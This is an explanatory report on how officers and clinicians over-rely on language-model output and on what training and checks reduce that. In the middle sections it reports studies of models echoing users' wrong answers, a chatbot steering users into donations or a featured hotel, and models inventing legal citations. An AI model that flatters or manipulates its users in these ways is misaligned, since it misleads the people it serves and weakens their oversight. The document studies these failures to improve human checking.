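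An early experiment suggests that how well people monitor an automated system depends on whether its reliability is steady, as well as on how accurate it is. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulation while an automated aid monitored the engines. The aid's reliability stayed fixed at about 88% or about 56% for some people, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. Those with the changing aid caught far more of its failures, even though the aid fixed at 56% failed often. The volunteers weren't professional pilots, and they were doing other tasks at the same time, which is when this kind of inattention usually appears.

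Greater accuracy can therefore bring less benefit than expected. Suppose a model makes errors in ten of every 100 drafts and officers catch eight of them, so two get through. A better model makes errors in only three, but if officers check less carefully and catch only 30% of them, about two still get through.

However, checking less as a system improves is sometimes reasonable. If a check takes 20 minutes and catches every error, and a missed error takes ten hours to fix, checking saves time on average only when more than about 3.3% of drafts contain an error. An officer should check every draft from a model that makes errors in 10% of them, but could reasonably skip the check at 3%. If an error could send a convoy down a mined road, she should check even at 0.1%. Instructors who give trainees an accuracy figure should therefore also teach them how serious an error would be. Otherwise, trainees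 may take "97% accurate" to mean that checking is unnecessary.

### One score for many tasks

A language model usually comes with benchmark scores, which are its results on standard sets of questions. Each score is an average, and the average depends on what the set contains. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time on task A, finding the regulation that covers a travel claim, and 58% of the time on task B, reconciling conflicting patrol reports. On a test that is 80% task A, it scores

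0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%

In an office where 80% of the work is task B, it is right

0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 58% = 66%

of the time. The benchmark score is honest, and the office still gets more than three times as many errors as it expected, 34 per 100 instead of 10. The office's own average has the same fault, because an officer who only reconciles patrol reports is working with a model that is right 58% of the time. She needs the figure for her task, which somebody would have to measure locally.

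Gaps of this size occur in practice. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports that language models averaged 84.8% on text-only radiology questions and 59.5% on questions that combined text with images. When the researchers reworded the questions to include misleading cues, a cue that appealed to authority cut accuracy on the text questions to 63.7%. The wording of a question can therefore change accuracy about as much as the type of question does, and a request in a headquarters might well mention which answer the general favours.

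Benchmark problems also tend to be tidier than real work. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that many benchmarks "focus on final answers or exam-style questions", whereas real care involves uncertainty and changing information. Staff work also involves uncertainty and information that changes.

A more basic difficulty is deciding what to count. Mammography software gives one answer per scan, but a one-page estimate from a language model may contain 30 statements. If each statement has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 are right is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. The same model could therefore be correctly described as 98% accurate per statement or 55% accurate per page. Neither figure reflects omissions, such as the fuel trucks that the estimate left out.

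The medical measures suit some staff tasks. US Transportation Command, for example, built a tool that decides whether each State Department cable is important. Suppose 40 of 2,000 cables are important, and the tool selects 60, of which 36 are important. Its sensitivity is 90% (36 of 40) and its positive predictive value is 60% (36 of 60). An officer who reads the selection will soon notice the 24 unimportant cables and may conclude that the tool is overcautious. She won't see the four important cables it missed unless someone searches the other 1,940. Daily use can therefore give her a fair idea of the positive predictive value but almost none of the sensitivity, which she needs to guard against omission errors.

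### A warning light for each answer

An average accuracy, even for the right task, doesn't show which outputs are wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that combined an average with a rating for each case. In their randomised trial, 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial required all the physicians to have had at least ten hours of training in using a language model.

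The comparison group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical questions, followed by a numerical rating and a traffic light for the case in front of them. The rating was the average confidence of three language models from different families. The trial plan on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists the planned models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. A red light meant that their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. Orange meant that it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%, and green meant that all three models were completely confident.

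Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A gain that large would be unlikely if the cues did nothing, but the true benefit could range from trivial to substantial. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

The result is encouraging because all the physicians had training and the cues still helped. In the same group's 2025 trial, planted errors had misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course. But Qazi and colleagues always showed the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The benchmark figure might have made physicians more careful in general, or they might have ignored it and followed the light. A trial with four groups could test this by giving physicians neither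 cue, only the figure, only the light, or both. The answer matters to instructors because they can put an average on a slide, but a rating for each new case has to be built into the software.

The overall score also doesn't show that physicians' reliance was better calibrated. Physicians could earn up to 18 points per case for the leading diagnosis and smaller amounts for other plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the next steps, according to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2026). A gain of about 7.6 points could mean that they improved equally on all six cases, or that they gained 20 points on the three with faulty advice and lost 5 on the three with sound advice because the cues had made them doubt everything. Separate results for sound and faulty advice would distinguish these possibilities.

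Planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. If a researcher alters a sound recommendation that GPT-5.1 produced, GPT-5.1 has a good chance of noticing the change when it rates the result. But if the mistake is its own, it may well repeat the reasoning that led to it and rate the answer highly. The other raters may share the mistake if they learned from similar text. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of errors. All three will miss only 0.8% of errors if they fail independently, but 20% if they fail on the same cases. If the models share mistakes, a green light is much weaker evidence than the agreement of three models suggests, though a red light is still a good reason to look again.

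The colours come from comparing a model's confidence with its benchmark accuracy, which makes sense only if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. This assumption is also doubtful, because models are usually overconfident. A light based on their confidence could therefore stay orange when it should be red.

An office with several models could still try something similar. Suppose a draft contains 100 statements, ten of them wrong, and a second model compares it with the source reports. If the model flags seven of the ten errors and nine of the 90 correct statements, the officer has 16 statements to check, seven of them wrong. Choosing 16 statements at random would turn up one or two errors. The flags would give her a place to start, but she would need to know how well the second model performs on reports like hers, which she could learn only by testing it on drafts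 with known errors.

The medical cases all had known answers, so the researchers could tell when a light was wrong. An office that put the same three colours on forecasts of enemy action might wait months to learn whether green forecasts come true more often than red ones.

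## Teaching about AI in general

An instructor who lacks facts about a particular model can still teach what is true of language models in general. They build text one fragment at a time, they can invent things, and their answers depend on how the user words the request. A course on these facts stays current when the provider replaces the model. But the facts apply to sound and faulty drafts alike, so an officer can't tell from them which kind she is reading, and any benefit depends on how she uses them.

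### What a course contains

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian school students a text that took about four minutes to read. The text explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next word fragment, described its main risks with screenshots of invented answers, and gave tips on writing requests. Doctors in Pakistan took a 20-hour course on similar topics: what language models can do, how to write requests and how to evaluate the output critically.

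Other courses add practice. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged about 13 to 15. After an explanation of how models work and fail, small groups received a goal and a ready-made request. They predicted whether the request would get a good answer, sent it, judged the result, and rewrote the request or continued the exchange if needed.

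*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents and tests LLMimic, a tutorial in which the learner plays the part of a language model. She picks the next word fragment, then imitates sample answers, then chooses the better of two acceptable answers and earns a reward for choosing well. These steps match the main stages of a real model's training, and the tutorial uses them to explain why a model's output can be biased or persuasive.

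To count as reliance training, a course has to make people reject more wrong output without making them reject much more of the right output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates three steps on which this depends: scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). An officer may know that models leave things out but not suspect the summary on her screen. She may suspect it but have no time to open forty reports, or open them and still overlook the fuel trucks. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. So when a course fails, its designers often can't tell which step went wrong.

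Watching trainees work is a better way to measure what they learned than asking them. In the French study, pupils' questionnaire answers about their attitudes to AI and trust in it had almost no correlation with their task scores (0.01). Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. A survey at the end of a course could therefore count that extra confidence as success.

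### Trials of short lessons

The most direct test of teaching people about AI is to teach a randomly chosen group, leave another untaught, and then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong output from a language model. The experiment with Boston consultants randomised training, but the people given a problem that GPT-4 got wrong were not also given a comparable one that it got right. Puppart and Aru's experiment was much smaller, but it measured both how often people accepted wrong advice and how often they rejected right advice. They gave 36 students eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, which was wrong on four of them. Nineteen of the students had read the full teaching text, and the other 17 had read only its introduction.

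| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right advice | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Made the right choice about the advice, all puzzles | 57% | 62.5% |

The bottom row can be calculated from the other two because half the advice was wrong. The taught students made slightly worse choices overall, since they lost more by rejecting right advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice. Only the increase in rejecting right advice was statistically significant. With so few students, the effect on accepting wrong advice could be anywhere from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so the trial can't rule out a useful reduction.

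Some details of the experiment complicate the comparison. The comparison group read only the introduction, which described ChatGPT's strengths and may have made them readier to accept its advice. The researchers also excluded five people who had skimmed the full text in under 30 seconds, which removed careless readers from the taught group alone. Finally, the taught students didn't report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the others, so the text may have failed to teach its most important content.

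Rejecting bad advice often didn't help the students either. Across both groups, they rejected wrong advice 69 times but then found the right answer only 22 times. Guessing among the four options would have produced about 17. Many probably rejected the advice without finding what was wrong with it. A staff officer who distrusts an estimate without knowing why is in a similar position, because she still has to give the commander an answer.

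Short lessons sometimes work. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance on an AI system's advice. But Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way they trust ChatGPT.

The French workshop gave more encouraging results with language models. Two days after it, Clerc and colleagues gave six science problems to 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who hadn't. Each problem came with a suggested request to the model, and half of these requests left out information the model needed. After using an incomplete request, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the model's answers were correct. Their final answers scored only a little higher,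 at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

The workshop pupils seem to have become more discriminating as well as more suspicious. When untrained pupils replaced a good request with one of their own, their answers got worse, but trained pupils' answers showed no similar decline. However, the school's timetable decided which classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 workshop pupils missed the test. The workshop also didn't teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is most of what an officer with forty reports has to do.

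Unlike the Estonian text, the French workshop included practice, which may explain why it did better. But the workshop was also nearly 30 times as long, and the pupils and tasks were different. The Marine Corps' 45-minute course, which relies on interviews with experts, is more like the text than the workshop.

Even people who have learned to ask better questions may not get independent answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 adults rank items for survival scenarios, discuss their rankings with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. Everyone watched a video about AI and its tendency to agree with users. One group then learned general tips for writing requests, while the other learned to leave out personal assumptions, ask for criticism and demand evidence. The more wrong items people started with, the more wrong items the model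 recommended.

The special tips didn't reduce the share of users' wrong items that the model repeated, though the model became less likely to put them in the same positions as the users had. People given these tips produced final rankings no better than those of the group with general tips. Everybody had some training, so the experiment couldn't measure the video's effect. But an officer who asks a model to comment on her own list of likely enemy routes may likewise get back a tidier list that still lacks the right route, even if she knows that models tend to agree with users.

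### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The doctors in Pakistan had far more teaching than the pupils, but errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations still lowered their scores. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had all completed the 20-hour course. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

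Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These are averages over all six cases. If the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice as large.

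This trial shows that 20 hours of teaching leaves a substantial problem, so a hospital or headquarters can't treat a certificate from such a course as protection. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points to the same errors, the course halved the loss. If they would have lost 14, as the trained doctors did, it made no difference, and if they would have lost 7, it made things worse. The trial therefore can't support the conclusion that AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, drew from it, that "the solution isn't better education".

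Some of the 14 points may not reflect misplaced trust. A doctor who spotted a planted error and ignored the recommendation still had to solve the case alone, while doctors in the other group were given a sound answer. She could score lower without having been misled. A third group, working on the same cases without recommendations, would have made it possible to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

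An earlier trial by the same group suggests that good advice helped such doctors a lot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained doctors completed up to six cases each. Those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Yet the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The doctors must have rejected some of its good suggestions or failed to elicit them, and the scores don't show which. A course that taught only suspicion might have protected doctors from the planted errors in the later trial but led them to miss even more good advice in this one.

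Neither the Pakistani trial nor an American one compared trained doctors with untrained ones, so even together they can't show how much of the large gain in Pakistan came from the training. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 American doctors without giving them a comparable course. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with a language model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The lack of training might explain the smaller gain, but the American doctors also started from 74%, while the Pakistani doctors started from about 43% and had much more room to improve.

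### Cadets and aircraft silhouettes

The best military evidence comes from West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, compares 236 cadets surveyed in May 2025 with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The public sample came from a 2022 survey and included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university. All cadets learn the basics of AI and of working with it responsibly, so the study partly compares people with and without such teaching.

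Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds. In most of the timed rounds, after answering, they received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

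In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. These rates include rounds where the advice was sound and couldn't mislead anyone, which were about half the total. For the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that about 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's followed that advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

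The study also reports that the two groups rejected right advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues counted right advice as rejected if the person didn't switch to it. The cadets' percentages cover 516 rounds, roughly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI only confirmed a correct first answer. A cadet who keeps a correct answer hasn't rejected anything, so the true rejection rate for either group could be much lower.

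The teaching at West Point may explain why wrong advice misled cadets less often than the public, but so might other differences between the two groups, since people weren't assigned to West Point at random. Cadets were already better at the task, answering 77% correctly in the practice rounds against the public's 52%, and people who know the answer have less reason to defer. The cadet sample was 72% male and the public sample 43%. The two surveys were also three years apart, with publicity about AI in between. Cadets were still misled less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age, trust in AI and an index of AI knowledge and experience, but the researchers don't claim to have found the cause.

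In the adjusted analysis, people with more AI knowledge and experience did not follow wrong advice less often, which is mild evidence against the idea that learning about AI made the difference. The index of knowledge and experience is crude, though, because its knowledge component is based on two quiz questions. Earlier work by Horowitz and Kahn also suggests that a little knowledge can make people overconfident before more knowledge corrects them, and a test for a steady trend could miss that pattern.

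The cadets also switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between the two. Paying attention to testing is a good habit for someone who will work with certified equipment. But an officer drafting an estimate with a language model usually has no such description, because nobody has tested the model on her task.

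Identifying aircraft differs from staff work in other ways. In the easier rounds, a cadet could compare the picture with a guide and see whether the adviser was right. A one-page estimate contains dozens of claims, and checking some of them takes much longer than the ten seconds she had for an aircraft. The experiment also measured only commission errors, so it can't show whether cadets would notice a missing report.

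### Persuasion and warning labels

Fan and colleagues tested the role-play tutorial in a randomised experiment with 274 American adults. The comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated cause, or steered them towards a featured hotel. People who did the tutorial rated their own AI literacy higher (55.2 against 51.4 on a ten-question scale), and their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower.

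A 42% fall in odds is a smaller fall in probability. If half the untrained people gave in, about 37% of the trained ones would. The evidence is also weak, because the confidence interval runs from a reduction of about two thirds to almost none. More importantly for reliance training, donating to charity and booking a featured hotel aren't mistakes. Most of what the experiment measured had no right answer, so resisting the chatbot more often doesn't show better calibration. The tutorial had also taught people about persuasion in particular. A general loss of trust is unlikely to explain the difference, because trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

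The simplest form of teaching is a label on the screen, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. In the trial with medical students by Kıyak and colleagues, that notice made no meaningful difference. Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. They summarise an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes image-classification experiments in which calls for scepticism tended to make performance worse.

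A label that never changes can make people object more often, but it doesn't help them choose what to object to. Suppose ten of 100 drafts are faulty. An officer catches four of them and wrongly objects to nine of the 90 sound ones. After a stern warning, she catches five and wrongly objects to 18, which is one more error found and nine more false objections. The Estonian students' results show a similar pattern.

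More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who told people where an AI system tended to fail. This improved both error detection and reliance on the system in three kinds of task. But somebody has to study a particular system to learn where it fails, so this teaching needs part of a failure catalogue.

### Safeguards instead of training

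Some critics take these results as a reason to stop relying on the user. Mikey Dickerson, the founding administrator of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times that a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". He wrote that nobody can concentrate for long on a job that mostly involves doing nothing, and that the skills needed to supervise the machine fade.

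His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with poorly explained error messages, and operators could continue by pressing P. Because the messages rarely meant anything, some operators restarted the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the software did malfunction, they pressed P as usual. Six patients received overdoses, and three died. General lessons about software errors would hardly have helped, because the operators couldn't tell a dangerous message from a harmless one.

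AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, makes the point more mildly, warning that people don't always review AI output effectively and consistently. Judges in several countries, for example, have penalised lawyers for filing AI-generated documents with invented citations. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that had recorded 1,434 cases of AI fabrication in legal proceedings by May 2026. These errors have continued even though lawyers are professionally responsible for what they file, much as Marines are accountable for what they produce with GenAI.mil.

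On this view, the money should go into systems that make fewer errors or expose them. A model can draw on verified documents, and a second reviewer can check its output before the user sees it. Regulators or buyers can require such features. ARI wants Congress to require them through certification before purchase. But regulation doesn't always change a system's design. Part of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires disclosure, such as telling people they are dealing with AI, and general notices have had little effect in trials.

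Dickerson's argument applies best to people who only approve. An officer who has read the patrol reports and uses the model's draft as one aid among several does much more. Her role becomes more like the Therac-25 operator's if her superiors come to expect the estimate in 15 seconds, because she then has time only to press "send".

Better systems also don't remove the need for capable users. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. Language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models identified them in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. Design features can also backfire. Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong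 ones. Links help only if users open them and understand what they find, and a course can teach users to do both.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from a model when they also have AI literacy training or a workflow built for collaboration, which is an argument for combining the two. In the 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, on-screen cues improved doctors' scores, but all the doctors had been trained, so the trial can't show whether the cues would have worked without training. If they would have worked just as well, an organisation could spend less on courses and more on designing the cues.

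## Training people to check the work and to do it unaided

Commanders already rely on new staff officers as general-purpose advisers. A major who joins a headquarters on Monday may summarise patrol reports on Tuesday and draft an evacuation plan on Wednesday. Her rank and course certificates are formal approvals of a kind, but nobody has measured her accuracy at either task or listed the ways she tends to go wrong. The commander will still act on her work. If he is right to do so, people can learn to rely on an adviser without the facts that come with a certified machine, and the case against transferring the old training to language models is weaker than it looked.

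### What a commander knows about a new officer

US Army majors can spend about ten months at a staff college, where instructors watch them write estimates and plans. A commander can infer a lot from this schooling because human abilities tend to be correlated. For example, an officer who writes sound plans can almost certainly count vehicles. Language models have passed many professional exams, but their abilities are so uneven that a pass is poor evidence of how well they do any task the exam didn't cover.

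The commander also has her record. Earlier commanders have evaluated her, and he can start her on papers that somebody else will review before he gives her harder ones. In principle, a model could have a much better record than any officer, because thousands of people use the same version. A service that collected their drafts and the errors they found could learn more about the model in a week than a commander learns about one officer in a year. But somebody would have to collect and score those drafts, and part of the record would become outdated with each new version.

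A good officer makes clear what she is unsure about. Colin Powell used to ask intelligence staff for what they knew and what they didn't know before asking what they thought, and Lawfare describes an early test of GPT-4 based on that request. A model will list points of uncertainty if the user asks, but the confidence it reports is a weak guide to which of its statements are wrong. Officers also bluff, but a commander who works with one for months learns how seriously to take her hesitation.

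An officer who invents a source can lose her career, which gives her a reason to check before she signs. A model faces no such penalty, so the responsibility falls on whoever forwards its draft. An officer's faults also change slowly. If she underrated the enemy's supply lines in May, she will probably do it again in June, and the commander can allow for that. A provider can replace a model between one briefing and the next, and the new model may have different faults.

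The commander can also ask her how she reached a conclusion, and she can name the reports she used and the ones she set aside. *Artificial Intelligence for Analysis*, which the CIA published in December 2023, objects that users of language models can't check how a model weighed information, or even which information it used. A model will answer the commander's question, but its explanation is also generated text and may not describe how it reached the conclusion.

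The comparison therefore answers the argument only in part. People can rely sensibly on an adviser whose reliability nobody has measured, but most of what makes this possible is missing in a model. But some of the commander's confidence comes from checks in his own headquarters. A chief of staff reads the major's paper before he does, other sections object to it, and anyone can ask the major for the report behind a claim. These procedures work no matter who or what drafted the paper, so they are the part of the comparison most worth teaching.

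### Licensing a model like a clinician

Some medical writers want AI systems to be tested and supervised more like the new officer. Blumenthal and Patel argued in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2024 that generative AI in the clinic resembles a clinician more than a device, and suggested regulating it accordingly, with exams, supervised practice and continuing review. Bressman and colleagues made a similar case in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). Utah has planned something close to supervised practice for an AI system that renews routine prescriptions. Under a pilot the state announced in January 2026, doctors were to review the system's first 250 renewals in each class of drug before it worked alone.

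Examiners can test a model on far more cases than any doctor could complete, which is the one advantage of licensing a model over licensing a person. If the model makes no dangerous errors in 10,000 cases, examiners can be 95% confident that its true rate of such errors on similar cases is below about 3 in 10,000.

Examiners trust the exams for doctors partly because the scores predict how well doctors practise. Norcini and colleagues found in 2014 that hospital patients in Pennsylvania were less likely to die if their foreign-trained doctors had scored higher on the US licensing exam. There isn't yet comparable evidence that models' exam scores predict how well they would help patients. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models that did very well alone gave members of the public no measurable help, so a licence that a model earned alone might be a poor guide to the care patients would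 get.

Discipline is also harder with a model than with a doctor, because the threat of losing a licence can't make a model more careful. Withdrawing the licence would take the tool away from every hospital at once, instead of removing one doctor. Every copy of the model may misjudge the same drug interaction. A regulator would also have to decide how much a licensed model can be retrained before it must be assessed as a new candidate.

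In staff work, a licence could supply something like the officer's schooling, but it wouldn't make a model's expressions of doubt more informative or lead the model to check its sources. Users would still have to do the checking.

### Writing one's own answer first

An officer who reads a model's draft first tends to look for reasons to agree with it. If she writes down her own answer beforehand, she can easily see where the two disagree and investigate those points. Suppose she would be wrong on 20% of factual questions and the model on 10%, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, exactly one of them will be wrong on 26, and both will be wrong on two. If she checks the sources whenever the answers differ, and the sources settle the question, at most two errors will remain instead of the model's ten. More will remain if she and the model tend to get the same questions wrong.

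Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 online volunteers to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrate, with help from a simulated AI. Some volunteers had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to request it and some had to wait for it. As a group, they followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation straight away, although they still followed some. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more, so the method may help least with trainees who don't enjoy it, the ones an instructor most needs to help.

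A smaller experiment with professionals found a drawback to having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong, so their reliance wasn't calibrated. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer had apparently made them attached to it.

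Giving one's own answer before seeing the AI's does not always produce better answers either. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 clinicians diagnosing written cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. The AI alone scored 90%, so clinicians had few chances to benefit from resisting bad advice. Answering first is most likely to help when the model is often wrong or an error would be serious.

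Answering first adds more time to some tasks than to others. Fogliato and colleagues found that it didn't slow down the radiologists, who had to look at each X-ray anyway. But an officer can't write her own count of enemy vehicles without reading the forty patrol reports, which is most of the work the model was supposed to save. She could read ten of them and note what they show before opening the draft, but there would be only a one-in-four chance that the ten included the report of the fuel trucks. She may need only five minutes to choose between two plans she already knows. She should keep her answer out of the request, so that the model doesn't just agree with it.

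### Tracing claims to their sources

Analysts had a duty to trace claims to their sources long before they had language models. An intelligence official interviewed by Fortune (2024) said analysts must be able to annotate and explain "with full certainty" the data they cite, and that generative AI had not changed this. Tracing catches false statements because usually no passage in the source supports them.

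Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied what happens when answers come with sources. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. These people looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. In an experiment that followed, 308 people answered difficult factual questions using "Theta", an invented model whose answers the researchers prepared in advance. Each person saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

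Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources calibrated reliance better, increasing it on right answers by less than explanations did but reducing it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The evidence for this last finding is limited, because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. But it suggests a simple exercise in which trainees read a draft only for internal contradictions, such as twelve vehicles in one paragraph and six in the next.

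Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users of an AI search tool rarely clicked on the sources. Those who do click may find that the source doesn't support the claim. Wu and colleagues reported in 2025 that when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search on, the sources it cited did not support about 30% of its statements. Newer models may do better, but an instructor should still teach trainees to find the sentence in the source that supports the claim.

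Even a careful officer can trace a claim to its sources and still accept a mistake. In the draft that counts twelve vehicles, both patrols did report six, so the total will pass if she only checks that each report exists and contains that number. She has to compare the times and places to see that both patrols met the same convoy. Trainees therefore need practice in tracing a claim back to the event the reports describe, especially when a model has combined several reports.

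Tracing also starts from what the draft contains, so it can't find what the draft left out. To find omissions, the officer has to start with a report and look for it in the estimate. Human staffs and older computer systems miss things too. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times account of the inquiry into a strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that its systems didn't share information. The note never reached the target file, so checking the documents in that file wouldn't have revealed it.

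If each statement takes two minutes to trace, tracing all 30 in a one-page estimate takes an hour. An officer with less time could check a random sample, but she could easily miss errors. If three of the 30 statements are wrong, checking five gives her a 43% chance of finding at least one, and checking ten gives her a 72% chance. She will usually do better to start with the statements that would change the commander's decision if they were false.

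### Having to justify the result

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look at the evidence before they make it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this with students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. In their 1999 experiment, students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, while those whose aid stayed silent on the same events responded correctly to only 59%. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), they told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those held accountable for other things, such as response speed, showed no comparable improvement. A headquarters that praises officers for producing a summary in 15 seconds is rewarding speed when it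 should hold them accountable for accuracy.

The method may work less well on professionals. In a 1998 simulator experiment with 25 airline pilots, the same researchers and a colleague found that telling pilots they would have to account for their decisions made no significant difference. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals who care about their work gain little from a reminder, or careful pilots are more likely to report feeling accountable. Officers resemble the pilots more than they resemble the students, so the Marine Corps' rule that users are accountable for what they produce may not change much by itself.

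How people are held accountable seems to matter. Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review found that accountability encourages careful thinking when people know about it before they form an opinion, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and expect the audience to care about how they decided rather than about a particular outcome. When people know the audience's view, they tend to adopt it. If a general has already announced what the enemy will do, an officer who must defend an estimate to that general may therefore check less, because a draft that agrees with the general is easy to defend.

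A chief of staff could meet those conditions by choosing two statements at random from every paper and asking the officer to show the report that supports each. Suppose an officer never checks her drafts and 10% of their statements are unsupported. Two questions will expose an unsupported statement in only 19% of her papers, but the chance of exposing at least one over ten papers is 88%. At two minutes a question, this takes about four minutes a paper, plus any time officers now spend preparing for the questions. The chief of staff doesn't need to know anything about the model. The questions work only for statements that have a source.

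### Working without the model

All these checks assume that the officer could do the work herself. She can't write a useful answer first or recognise a strange identification if she has lost the skill or never had it. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, accepts that generative AI might take over the routine summarising of fragmented reports, with people checking, but warns that such tools could weaken analysts' ability to think for themselves. Handing over the summarising could contribute to this, because junior analysts learn to read reports partly by summarising them.

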